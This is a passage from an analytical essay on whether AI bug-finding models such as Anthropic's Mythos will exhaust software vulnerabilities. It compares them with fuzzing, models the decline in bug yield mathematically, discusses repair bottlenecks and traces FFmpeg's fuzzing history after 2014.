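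What counts as a newcomer is unclear when the searcher is an AI. The security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote in February 2026 that "given enough agents, all bugs are shallow", and repeated the line in Embrace The Red's *Given Enough Agents, All Bugs Become Shallow*. He was adapting Eric Raymond's saying about open source, replacing "eyeballs" with "agents". But if the bounty results apply to AI, a thousand copies of one model may be more like one tireless researcher than a thousand different ones. A new model with different strengths would then be more useful than another thousand copies.

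New code can introduce more vulnerabilities to find even if bug-finding methods stop improving. Geer (2019) used a rule of thumb of 40 flaws per thousand lines of new code and assumed that 1% of flaws are vulnerabilities. FFmpeg 9.0 added nearly 85,000 lines, which would mean about 34 new vulnerabilities. Geer also cited the security company Veracode's rate of one vulnerability per 10,000 lines, which would mean eight or nine. Neither rate comes from media parsers, so these estimates are only a guide to scale. But at either rate, FFmpeg would never run out of vulnerabilities unless its developers caught most of these flaws before release.

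### Repair sets the pace

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that finding vulnerabilities was no longer what held security back. The limit was now "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" what AI had found. The argument has three premises:

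1. Finding a bug protects nobody until someone checks it, fixes it and releases the fix.
2. AI has reduced the cost of finding bugs much more than the cost of those later steps.
3. Few people can do the later steps well, and a project can't quickly get more of them.

It would follow that software becomes safer only as fast as people repair it, however many bugs AI can find.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, set this out as a sum of costs:

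C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

The cost of finding and fixing a flaw includes generating candidate reports (C_G), validating them (C_V), working out how much harm the flaw could do (C_I), preparing a patch and tests (C_R), and reviewing and releasing the fix (C_T). AI has reduced C_G the most. Suppose a repaired flaw costs $2,000 in total, including $400 for generating reports. Even if AI made that part free, the total would fall by only a fifth. The total could also rise, because people may generate more reports when each one costs less, and somebody has to check them all.

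Checking alone can cost as much as searching. Pesoli and colleagues assumed that an expert would need between half an hour and two hours to check each of the 112 reports that Anthropic had sent to Firefox, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. At $100 to $250 an hour, checking them all would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. They had no figures for the hours Mozilla actually spent, so this shows only that checking could easily cost more than the $5,000 to $20,000 they assumed for running the model.

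In open-source projects, volunteers do much of this work unpaid. Even a false report can take an evening, because a maintainer may have to work through unfamiliar code to confirm that nothing is wrong. Anthropic wrote that several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to report bugs more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic didn't name them, but the complaint fits its disclosure counts. Maintainers had so far patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported, though many of those reports were recent and Anthropic expected more patches soon.

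Geer foresaw something like this in 2019. He thought AI might become very good at finding bugs, but that hardly any large organisation would let it fix them unsupervised. Known bugs could then pile up faster than anyone could deal with them.

AI can now write patches. *SoK* (2026), a November review with authors at the US standards agency NIST, found that even before Mythos, AI agents had discovered, checked and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Companies have also used AI to patch their own code quickly, and Anthropic counted over 2,100 such repairs in three weeks. It said these repairs were faster than in open source largely because a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. So AI may ease the shortage of people who can write fixes, but projects still lack people they trust to approve them.

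According to the same review, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix hadn't noticeably changed. Perhaps maintainers are keeping up better than Anthropic's account implies. Or the delay may occur before the report, since a maintainer's response time doesn't include findings that a company hasn't yet reported.

The FFmpeg campaign suggests that the limits on repair and on the supply of bugs are connected. Niedermayer kept up with Google partly because Google was finding fewer bugs. Today's shortage of repairers could be serious for a year or two and then ease if Holley is right about depletion, but it could last longer if new models keep finding bugs that earlier ones missed.

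### Fuzzing is a poor guide

The case against the whole comparison with fuzzing rests on differences in what AI can do:

1. A fuzzer needs an automatic sign of failure, usually a crash or a sanitizer report, while AI can compare what code does with what it ought to do.
2. People have to set up a fuzzer for each program, while they can apply AI to new source code with little preparation.
3. A fuzzer stops once it has a failing input, while AI can go on to write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, or a patch.

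If these differences are large enough, we can't use fuzzing's falling yield to predict when AI's will fall, or infer from fuzzing's history that AI will also come to serve defenders.

Carlini and colleagues made the comparison with fuzzing but also supply some of the evidence against it. They see a "qualitative difference" in Mythos's discovery of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder, which every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. Pesoli and colleagues consider a bug's age weak evidence of a finder's skill. An old bug may be in code attackers can't reach, or others may have known about it and kept quiet.

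The H.264 flaw also makes the program misuse memory, which AddressSanitizer can detect. It is therefore evidence that AI can reach bugs that fuzzers don't, but not that AI can recognise bugs that cause no crash. A flaw that Mythos found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, is a better example of the latter. It would have let an attacker forge certificates, for instance to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. A program can accept a forged certificate and keep running normally.

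Finding such logic errors depends on knowing what a program is supposed to do, and Pesoli and colleagues expect results to vary a lot between programs. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie pointed out that language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source projects. FFmpeg is one of those projects, so success there may not carry over to the software in a medical device. They also complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos raised false alarms. Anthropic has since partly answered this by reporting that reviewers, mostly from outside firms, confirmed about nine-tenths of the serious-looking findings they assessed.

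The differences could favour either side. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the same improvements made Mythos better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. On one set of Firefox flaws, an earlier Anthropic model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. A fuzzer leaves the skilled work of writing exploits to a person. Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) that automating this work gives unsophisticated attackers abilities "far beyond their understanding", and that AI companies can do little to stop people who run powerful models on their own machines. According to *SoK*, models that anyone can download have now caught up with the earlier AI agents at finding and checking vulnerabilities on their own.

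AI may also let attackers exploit far more of the flaws that are already public. Chauvin counted about 240 vulnerabilities that the US government added to its list of actively exploited ones in 2025, compared with around 4,000 that received a "critical" rating. He thinks the gap exists mainly because attackers lacked the time to exploit the rest. A published patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, so AI could help attackers reach users before they update. Pesoli and colleagues are less sure that cheaper exploits lead directly to more break-ins, because attackers can often buy stolen passwords or trick an employee for less.

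Defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can change the code. Once they fix a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against those users. A demonstration exploit can also help defenders by convincing a maintainer that a report deserves attention, and developers can have AI search new code before attackers see it. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier therefore agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but he added the condition that they patch quickly and get the patches to users. In another 2026 post on his blog, Schneier on Security, he wrote that finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, which makes the short term more dangerous, but he still expected defenders to come out ahead.

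Some simple arithmetic shows how both halves of that forecast could be right. Chauvin describes an attacker's stock of zero-days as the flaws the attacker has found, minus those that defenders have found too. Imagine a program with 1,000 flaws, in which attackers and defenders search independently and defenders repair everything they find:

| Share that defenders find | Share that attackers find | Flaws attackers can still use |
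|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 80% | 10% | 20 |

If both sides get better tools at the same time, attackers gain at first and keep that gain until each side can find about nine-tenths of the flaws. If defenders get the tools first, as Anthropic intended with Glasswing, attackers immediately lose most of their stock of flaws. Real searches are probably not independent. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who use the same model to find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders. Slow repair would help attackers.

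### Where the four views part

Maillart's team and Holley could both accept that a single method finds fewer bugs over time. They would disagree about whether this means that the program is running out of bugs or only that the method is running out of bugs it can find.

*Does AI reach different bugs from fuzzing?* Geer describes a second way to count frogs. If you mark and release 41 frogs, then catch 62 and find that only six have marks, the pond probably holds about 377. Similarly, a small overlap between the bugs found by AI and by fuzzing could mean that FFmpeg contains a great many bugs. It could also mean that the two methods tend to find different kinds of bugs, in which case fuzzing's results are little help in estimating how many are left for AI to find.

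*Is AI's yield already falling?* Chauvin's estimate implies that later models will find fewer old flaws in code that Mythos has thoroughly reviewed. Under renewal, each important advance would instead bring another large batch. Distinguishing the two requires comparing searches of the same code at similar cost, because a rising total may only mean that people spent more money or searched more programs.

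*Where do reports wait?* If most findings are still with the companies that made them, hiring more people to check and report them would help until maintainers had more reports than they could handle. If most are already with maintainers, faster reporting would only lengthen their queue.

A company can order its staff to work only on fixing bugs for a month, as Mozilla more or less did. FFmpeg depends heavily on volunteers, and nobody can order them to do the same. The companies that find FFmpeg's bugs could also write the patches, but its developers would still have to decide whether to trust those patches.

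## Why the yield of one method falls: the mathematics

The number of bugs found each month can look almost identical whether the program is running out of bugs or only out of bugs that the method can find. A few simple models show why, and what other evidence could distinguish the two cases.

### If every bug were equally easy to find

Suppose a program contains N bugs, and a fuzzer is equally likely to find each one. Developers fix each bug once the fuzzer finds it, and nobody adds new ones. Let p be the chance that one altered file exposes a particular bug. One file fails to expose the bug with probability 1 − p, and n files all fail to expose it with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718.

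It is more convenient to measure effort in time, t, than in files. Let λ be the rate at which the fuzzer finds any one bug, which is p times the number of files it tries per unit of time. Each bug then escapes until time t with probability e^(−λt), so on average the number found by time t is

F(t) = N(1 − e^(−λt))

The yield at that moment is λ times the number of bugs left. If half the bugs are gone, the yield has halved too.

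If a program has 1,000 bugs and a fuzzer has a 10% chance of finding each remaining bug in each round, it finds about 100 in the first round, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. About 98 bugs remain after 22 rounds and about 10 after 44.

We can calculate how many bugs this pool held from the fall in yield. If the yield drops by a tenth after the first 100 finds, those finds must have been a tenth of the bugs, so the pool started with 1,000. Geer's first frog calculation works the same way.

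### Bugs of unequal difficulty

Bugs differ enormously in difficulty. In the caption example, exposing the flaw took about six attempts without the four-letter label and billions with it.

So let each bug have its own chance per attempt, p_i, where i numbers the bugs from 1 to N. The expected number found after n attempts is the sum of their separate chances of being found:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

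If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug, the fuzzer has about a 10% chance of finding it in the first 100,000 attempts and will almost certainly find it within five million. In general, a bug that each attempt triggers with probability p_i tends to turn up after roughly 1/p_i attempts. After n attempts, the fuzzer has therefore found most of the bugs with p_i above 1/n and few of those with p_i well below it.

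Now suppose there are k bugs at each level of difficulty, where each level takes twice as many attempts as the one before. About k bugs need one to two million attempts, another k need two to four million, and so on. Going from one million attempts to two million finds about k bugs. Finding the next k takes two million more attempts, and the k after that take four million. The total therefore grows with the logarithm of the effort:

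S(n) ≈ constant + k log₂ n

Every doubling of the effort adds k bugs, and the yield per attempt falls in proportion to 1/n.

The table compares the pool of 1,000 equal bugs with an unequal pool in which the first round finds 100 bugs and each doubling finds 100 more.

| Rounds so far | Found, equal bugs | Found, unequal bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 190 | 200 |
| 4 | 344 | 300 |
| 8 | 570 | 400 |
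| 16 | 815 | 500 |
| 32 | 966 | 600 |
| 64 | 999 | 700 |

Round 32 finds about four bugs in the equal pool and about five in the unequal one, so it would be hard to tell the pools apart from that round alone. But the next 32 rounds find 33 more bugs in the equal pool and 100 more in the unequal one.

Geer's frog calculation would also badly underestimate the number of bugs in the unequal pool. Round two finds 100 bugs and round three finds about 58, which would imply that about 240 remained before round two. Rounds 2 to 64 actually find 600. The estimate is too low because the early rounds find the easy bugs, so the yield falls steeply at first.

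### Böhme and Falk's experiment

Real programs seem to resemble the unequal pool. For *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs to learn how many more bugs a tester would find by adding machines. The experiments used more than four years of processor time.

They simulated the extra machines by assuming that if one machine found a bug after 32 minutes, 32 machines would have found it after one minute. This requires the machines to share everything they learn instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

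Böhme and Falk's main evidence on vulnerabilities came from a Google test suite of 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. They ran LibFuzzer on each program for up to six hours and repeated this 20 times. Each doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of vulnerabilities, and a straight line explained over 97% of the variation. They found the same pattern in 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, where they counted how many fuzzing runs ended in a crash. They first removed the OSS-Fuzz projects' own seed files because the fuzzer often stopped discovering anything new almost immediately when it used them.

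By this rule, finding a fixed number of additional bugs requires multiplying the number of machines. Suppose Google used 25,000 machines until it stopped finding bugs, then found five more with 100 times as many machines. According to Böhme and Falk, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in the same time.

Finding the same bugs again is much easier than finding new ones. With 512 simulated machines, LibFuzzer needed less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But this result is nearly true by definition, because Böhme and Falk simulated the machines by dividing the original times by 512.

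They tested six programs separately with AFL, including FFmpeg, for at least 96 hours each. They measured how much code AFL reached and how many altered files it kept, but not bugs. In three of the six, each doubling of the machines added fewer kept files than the last, so progress was slower than logarithmic. In libxml2, which reads XML files, progress was sometimes faster than logarithmic. A 90-day run on libxml2 produced two straight lines with different slopes, so a forecast from the first would have missed the change.

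The vulnerability curves also covered very short campaigns, of one and eight minutes, and used simulated machines to represent longer ones. The curves are good evidence that some bugs are much harder to find than others, but not that the same line would continue for years. Böhme and Falk noted that the logarithmic rule fails if all bugs are equally easy to find or only one is left.

### Counting the bugs seen once

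Without assuming a particular curve, a tester can also estimate the chance that the next find will be new. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose a fuzzer has crashed a program 200 times. Sorting the crashes reveals 30 distinct bugs, and eight of these caused only one crash each. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next crash has a chance of about 8/200, or 4%, of coming from a new bug. In general the estimate is

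U ≈ f₁/n

where U is the chance that the next find is new, n is the number of finds so far, including repeats, and f₁ is the number of bugs seen exactly once.

This works because the next crash is in almost the same position as any crash already on the list. A crash on the list would have revealed a new bug to someone who had seen the other 199 only if its bug caused none of them, which is true of eight of the 200.

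The estimate is the chance that the next crash comes from an undiscovered bug, not the number of bugs left. A 4% chance could come from one undiscovered bug that causes 4% of crashes, or from 4,000 that each cause one crash in 100,000.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this and related methods from ecology to fuzzing, treating bugs or program paths as the species and altered files as the animals caught. He argued that the rare species a fuzzer has found are a good guide to those it hasn't, because the undiscovered ones are probably even rarer. In tests on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as AFL tried more files. But the estimates cover only species within the fuzzer's search space.

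The Good–Turing estimate also depends on finding the same bugs more than once, which fixing them prevents. Shape of Code (2023) describes a test in which eight fuzzers found 77 distinct mistakes in the program JasPer, hitting the same ones repeatedly because nobody fixed them. In Google's campaign, by contrast, Niedermayer kept fixing FFmpeg between rounds. Jurczyk and Coldwind published the number of distinct problems found in the first round, but not how often each one recurred. Without those counts, nobody can calculate how close they were to exhausting their method.

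### Residual risk and saturation

If a campaign has found no bugs, testers have no crashes to count, but they can still gauge the residual risk (the chance that the next file exposes a bug) by how often the fuzzer reaches new code. A fuzzer can't expose a bug in code it hasn't reached, so if it rarely reaches new code, it will rarely find bugs there.

One file can reach many new pieces of code at once, because they follow one another in the program. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that this makes the Good–Turing estimate far too high. In their example, the first file reaches 23 pieces, each seen once, so the estimated probability is 23/1, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the files that reached something seen only once, rather than the pieces of code. The estimate is then 1/1 after the first file and falls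 from there.

Tests of the new estimate covered eight programs. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate fell to that level after seven minutes, and the old one after almost six hours. Across the programs, the new estimate's typical error was about a fifth of the old one's.

Even so, the new estimate overstated the chance of finding a bug, because most newly reached code doesn't contain one. In four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the estimate was on average roughly 40 to 350 times too high. It is therefore useful as a cautious upper limit, but not for forecasting bug discoveries.

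Those results come mainly from fuzzing without coverage guidance, which resembles Google's early work on FFmpeg. Coverage guidance creates the opposite problem. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error rises during a guided campaign, so an estimate based on the whole campaign can be too low.

Estimating where a fuzzer will saturate is harder still. Researchers use similar methods to estimate how much code a fuzzer could ever reach, but *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) notes that the estimates tend to be too low. It sets out a plan to test whether they become reliable once the pieces of code seen exactly once no longer outnumber those seen exactly twice. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical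 Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposed another check on 12 such methods. Grouping the same data into 60-minute slices instead of 15-minute ones should give roughly the same estimate, and a method that fails this test is probably unreliable.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to one fuzzer with one set-up. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of Exiv2, a library for reading the data attached to photographs. OSS-Fuzz had been testing Exiv2 for more than three years when other researchers reported new vulnerabilities in it.

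The chance that a fuzzer finds a bug also differs from the chance that a user encounters one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applied Good–Turing to reports from people testing software before release. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimated chance that the next report would describe an unseen bug averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true 27.7%.

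They argue that the estimate also covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, because nobody can reach the hidden bug without first reaching the one in front. This works if the bug in front is also undiscovered. But if 100 testers all report the same crash on the opening screen, no bug appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, even though everyone may run into another crash after developers fix the first. Fixing a parser between rounds of fuzzing can expose hidden bugs in the same way. An attacker also differs from both a fuzzer and an ordinary user, because attackers deliberately look for files that hardly anyone would produce by accident.

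### An illustration: 36 rounds on FFmpeg

The equal-bug model gives a definite forecast for FFmpeg if we fill the gaps in the record with our own assumptions. Jurczyk and Coldwind reported about 130 problems in the first round and 1,120 commits in all. For illustration only, we assume that there were exactly 36 rounds, that each commit fixed one bug, and that the number of bugs found in each round was a constant fraction r of the number found in the round before.

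The total found in 36 rounds is then

130 × (1 + r + r² + … + r³⁵) = 130 × (1 − r³⁶)/(1 − r)

This comes to 1,120 when r is about 0.885. Each round finds about 11.5% of the remaining bugs, and the last round finds about two and leaves about 14. A maintainer who trusted this calculation in January 2014 could reasonably have concluded that the work was nearly done.

The estimate of how many bugs are left depends heavily on the number of rounds, which the two researchers gave only as "several dozen". With 24 rounds, about 75 bugs would be left, and with 60, less than one. Counting several commits as one bug also changes the estimate. With 36 rounds and 750 distinct bugs, less than one would be left.

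It depends even more on the assumption that the bugs are equally easy to find. The same two totals also fit a curve that becomes logarithmic after the first few rounds:

S(n) = A ln(1 + n/b)

Here n is the number of rounds, ln is the natural logarithm, and the constants A and b set the curve's height and how soon it flattens. With A about 426 and b about 2.8, the curve passes through 130 after one round and 1,120 after 36 rounds.

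| Bugs found | Equal bugs | Unequal bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 130 | 130 |
| Round 2 | 115 | 99 |
| Round 10 | 43 | 35 |
| Round 20 | 13 | 19 |
| Round 36 | 2 | 11 |
| Next 36 rounds together | 14 | 280 |

The numbers in both columns fall from round to round, as they typically did in the real campaign, but the forecasts for the next 36 rounds differ by a factor of 20. The missing counts for individual rounds, especially the last few, would have helped a great deal in choosing between the models. FFmpeg's history after January 2014 is a test of both forecasts, although it also includes changes that neither model allows for.

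### New code

One such change is new code. Let R be the number of bugs that the fuzzer could still find, and let a be the number of such bugs that developers add per round. In each round the fuzzer removes about λR bugs, so

change in R per round = a − λR

When *R* is large, the fuzzer removes bugs faster than developers add them, so *R* falls. It stops falling when *λR* equals *a*, which leaves *a*/*λ* bugs in the program. The yield then stays at about *a* bugs per round indefinitely.

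If developers add five findable bugs per round and the fuzzer finds 10% of those present, the number present will settle at about 50. A fuzzer that finds 20% will reduce this to 25. Its yield will jump from five to ten at first, then gradually fall back to five, because it can't keep finding bugs faster than people add them. So a steady yield doesn't mean the original pool is inexhaustible, and a better tool may make the program safer without permanently raising the yield.

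OSS-Fuzz's records roughly follow this pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million sessions in 878 projects, most of which OSS-Fuzz tested once a day. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in their first session, 20% in their second and 4.9% in their 26th. After that, the rate stayed near a median of 2.19%, with only a slight downward trend, through session 2,263.

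Under the logarithmic rule, the yield should fall roughly as 1/n, so by session 1,000 it should be tiny. Something must have been replenishing the supply of bugs, most likely new code. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. In their own data, coverage had changed in about four-fifths of the sessions that found a bug, but in only 39% of the others. However, some coverage changes could come from improvements to the fuzzing set-up, which would let the fuzzer reach old bugs for the first time. Their study also counted projects with at least one find, so a session that found ten bugs counted the same as one that found a single bug.

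New code can also add bugs that fuzzing never finds. In Mbed TLS, a cryptography library, the code grew steadily while the number of lines that OSS-Fuzz ran stayed almost constant. Any bugs in the code it didn't run would accumulate without affecting the fuzzer's yield.

### New methods

A new method changes how easy each bug is to find. Böhme and Falk quoted an objection to their results from Cornelius Aschermann, who wrote that "the difficulty of individual bugs/coverage are not fixed" and that better ways of altering files can reduce the effort needed by orders of magnitude.

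Let λ_i be the rate per round at which fuzzing finds bug i, and μ_i the rate at which the new method finds it. After n rounds of fuzzing, u rounds of the new method should find

Σ e^(−λ_i n) × (1 − e^(−μ_i u))

The first factor is the chance that fuzzing missed the bug, and the second is the chance that the new method finds it. The relationship between the two sets of rates matters most.

If the unequal pool in the first table began with 1,000 bugs, 300 are left after 64 rounds. A new method that is ten times as fast as fuzzing on every bug would find about 20 of them in one round, as many as ten more rounds of fuzzing would. Now suppose the new method would have found just as many bugs in the original program, but how easily it finds a bug is unrelated to how easily fuzzing does. Fuzzing has then removed 70% of the bugs that one round of the new method would have found at the start, so the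 round still finds the other 30%, or about 130. If the new method is best at the bugs that are hard to find by fuzzing, it will find more.

A large first batch therefore doesn't prove that a new method finds different kinds of bugs. A method that was merely a hundred times as fast as fuzzing would find about 120 bugs in its first round, nearly as many. To tell whether a new method was finding different kinds of bugs or just working faster, someone would have to examine which bugs it found, or compare it with fuzzing on an old version that nobody had fixed.

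Human bug hunters may be a milder example. In the bounty programmes that Maillart's team studied, the rate of discovery fell much more slowly than the 1/t decline implied by a logarithmic curve, perhaps because new hunters kept joining.

### What two finders can reveal

Two finders who search the same program separately can estimate how many bugs it contains. Suppose the first finds n₁ bugs, the second finds n₂, and m bugs appear on both lists. If the searches are independent, the first finder's share of the second finder's bugs should match the first finder's share of all N bugs:

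m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one search finds 60 bugs, another finds 40 and they share 12, the program has about 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 bugs. Together the searches have found 88, so about 112 remain. Geer's example of marked frogs uses the same idea. The simple formula, n₁n₂/m, would give about 424 frogs. His figure of 377 matches a common correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples and m is the number found in both.

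But finders are rarely independent. Suppose half of the 200 bugs are easy and half are hard, and each finder has a 50% chance of finding each easy bug and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. Each finds about 55 bugs. They share about 25, nearly all easy, so the formula gives 120 bugs instead of 200.

Shared blind spots have an even stronger effect. If neither finder can reach half of the program's bugs, those bugs can't appear on either list or affect the overlap. Two independent searches would give an accurate estimate of the number of reachable bugs, but their results wouldn't show that any others exist.

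The size of the error depends on how closely the two finders' strengths match. Let x_i and y_i be the chances that the first and second finder find bug i, let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over all the bugs, and let c be their covariance, which is positive when both finders tend to find the same bugs easy. The expected overlap is N(x̄ȳ + c), so the formula gives roughly

N / (1 + c/(x̄ȳ))

The estimate is below N when c is positive and above N when c is negative, which happens when the finders have opposite strengths. Fuzzing and AI could differ in some strengths and share some blind spots, such as parsers that neither can run properly, so it isn't obvious in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

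An AI system searching the 2026 version of FFmpeg can't find the bugs that Niedermayer fixed in 2012, so their absence from its results can't be used to estimate how many bugs both methods can find. A proper comparison would run both methods on the same unrepaired copy. Even then, the AI system might have an unfair advantage on old code, because its training data could include the published fixes.

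## FFmpeg after 2014: why fuzzing never finished

If all of FFmpeg's bugs had been equally easy to find, Google's crude fuzzing would have had only about 14 left to find after January 2014. Google announced OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, and by May 2017 the service had found 17 security vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). In August 2025, FFmpeg still had 57 open OSS-Fuzz reports.

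The forecast of 14 assumed that nobody would change the method or add bugs. Both assumptions were false, and the later record gives some idea of how much each mattered.

### Four processor cores after 2,000

Open Broadcast Systems (OBE) makes broadcasting software that depends on FFmpeg. After Google's thousand fixes, OBE saw FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format, crash on streams with lost packets or joins between recordings. OBE fuzzed the decoder, first with zzuf and then with AFL, on one server with four processor cores. Google had used up to 2,000 cores, but OBE still found new bugs, a few of which could easily crash the decoder in ordinary use.

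OBE suggested that Google might have tested only progressive video, which stores each picture whole, and not interlaced video, which stores it as two sets of alternate lines. Google might also have tested only frame threading, in which each processor thread decodes a different picture, and not slice threading, which has less delay and uses several threads to decode slices of the same picture. Or FFmpeg's developers might have changed the decoder enough to introduce new bugs.

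OBE didn't establish which explanation was right. If Google had left out interlaced video, more cores wouldn't have helped.

### A test program for each decoder

In Google's campaign, the demuxer had to accept a damaged file before the damage could reach a decoder. On 4 November 2016, Niedermayer (2016), in *[PATCH] doc/examples*, accepted a short test program by Google engineer Thomas Garnier that let a coverage-guided fuzzer send input directly to one decoder. By May 2017, developers could follow the instructions in Niedermayer's *[PATCH 4/4] doc/build_system* (2017) to build a separate test program for any decoder.

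They kept extending these tests. FFmpeg has several decoders for some formats, and at first a tester could choose only the format, not the decoder. Niedermayer changed this in *tools/target_dec_fuzzer* for version 3.4. In June 2018 he also let the fuzzer test the code that splits a stream into frames (*[PATCH 8/8] tools/target_dec_fuzzer* (2018)). By March 2024, according to FFmpeg's change history, James Almer had altered a setting for experimental decoders because without it they "will not even open". Until then, OSS-Fuzz could find almost nothing in those decoders, however long it ran.

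Changes like these let a fuzzer reach old code for the first time, so finds can rise even if nobody has made FFmpeg worse. Choosing a different fuzzer can have the same effect. For FuzzBench's *2024-05-20-new-bug-ffmpeg report* (2024), Google's system for comparing fuzzers ran four of them on FFmpeg, 20 times each for 23 hours:

| Fuzzer | Average number of code branches reached |
|---|---|
| AFL++, a successor to AFL | 20,152 |
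| honggfuzz | 19,732 |
| libFuzzer | 15,812 |
| AFL | 14,087 |

Even the worst AFL++ run reached more branches than the best libFuzzer run. LibFuzzer might have caught up with more time, but a tester who used it for only a day would have missed a lot of code that AFL++, which is also free, could reach.

The media player mpv uses FFmpeg, and its developers run their own fuzzing. Kacper Michajlow, an mpv developer, listed 14 patches related to this fuzzing that he had sent to FFmpeg between March and July 2024. Michajlow (2024), in *[OSS-Fuzz] Have you considered enabling memory sanitizer?*, said they were "maybe nothing significant". He couldn't see FFmpeg's private OSS-Fuzz reports, so FFmpeg's own tests may already have found some of the same bugs.

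Mozilla used to fuzz FFmpeg separately. It closed the tracking entry for that work, Mozilla's *[meta] Fuzzing*, because OSS-Fuzz now does it. This avoids duplicate work but removes a setup that might have found different bugs.

### Code that the tests miss

FuzzBench counted branches, so its results don't give the share of FFmpeg's code that fuzzers reach. Fuzzers may not be able to reach some of the code at all, because it is left out of the build they test. A ticket on FFmpeg's bug tracker quotes a fuzzing script, apparently adapted from OSS-Fuzz's, that omits network protocols, devices, three demuxers used in live streaming, and the muxers, which write container files. The developers may have changed the script since.

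Fuzzing can miss many vulnerabilities when it runs only a small share of a project's code. According to GitHub, one of its researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, another multimedia framework, in December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active test programs, which ran about 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 test programs, and the tests for the compression library bzip2 ran 93% of its code. The researcher partly blamed a false sense of security, saying that developers enrol a project, feel that Google is protecting it and stop checking what the tests do.

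Tests can also get worse if nobody maintains them. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) found that about 5% of OSS-Fuzz test programs lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. The share grew over longer periods, although overall OSS-Fuzz coverage stayed fairly stable. *Raise or Check?* (2026) cites a study in which 9.41% of OSS-Fuzz builds failed. OSS-Fuzz can't test the newest code until somebody repairs the failed build.

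Even a fuzzer that runs every line can miss bugs. GitHub's researcher gives the example of a web server that divides by zero only if one field in a request has exactly the value 4,312. A fuzzer ran the faulty line 1,910 times without hitting that value. Fuzzers also limit the size of each input and the time they spend on it. AFL's size limit is 1 megabyte, but one flaw in libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while a fuzzer typically allows each input a few thousandths of a second.

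### Old files and a new sanitizer

AddressSanitizer stops a program when it reads outside its allocated memory, but not when it reads allocated memory it hasn't yet written to. This uninitialised memory can hold data left over from earlier work, which a decoder might show as stray pixels or leak to an attacker. A different tool, MemorySanitizer, detects these reads.

OSS-Fuzz wasn't using MemorySanitizer on FFmpeg when Michajlow proposed it in June 2024. Niedermayer replied that he had assumed OSS-Fuzz used every sanitizer by default. Michajlow explained that it didn't because MemorySanitizer works properly only if developers also build all the libraries a program depends on in a special way. He submitted the change to OSS-Fuzz in July.

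A year later, FFmpeg's developers were fixing many bugs of this kind. *branch release/6.1 updated* (2025) records at least ten fixes for OSS-Fuzz finds in August. Six concern uninitialised memory, each in the decoder for a different format, and the message for one of them mentions MemorySanitizer. *branch release/5.1 updated* (2025) shows that the developers also applied one of the six, for the video format DXV, to release 5.1, which came out in 2022, so the bug was at least three years old. A fuzzer running without MemorySanitizer could have triggered it many times without detecting it.

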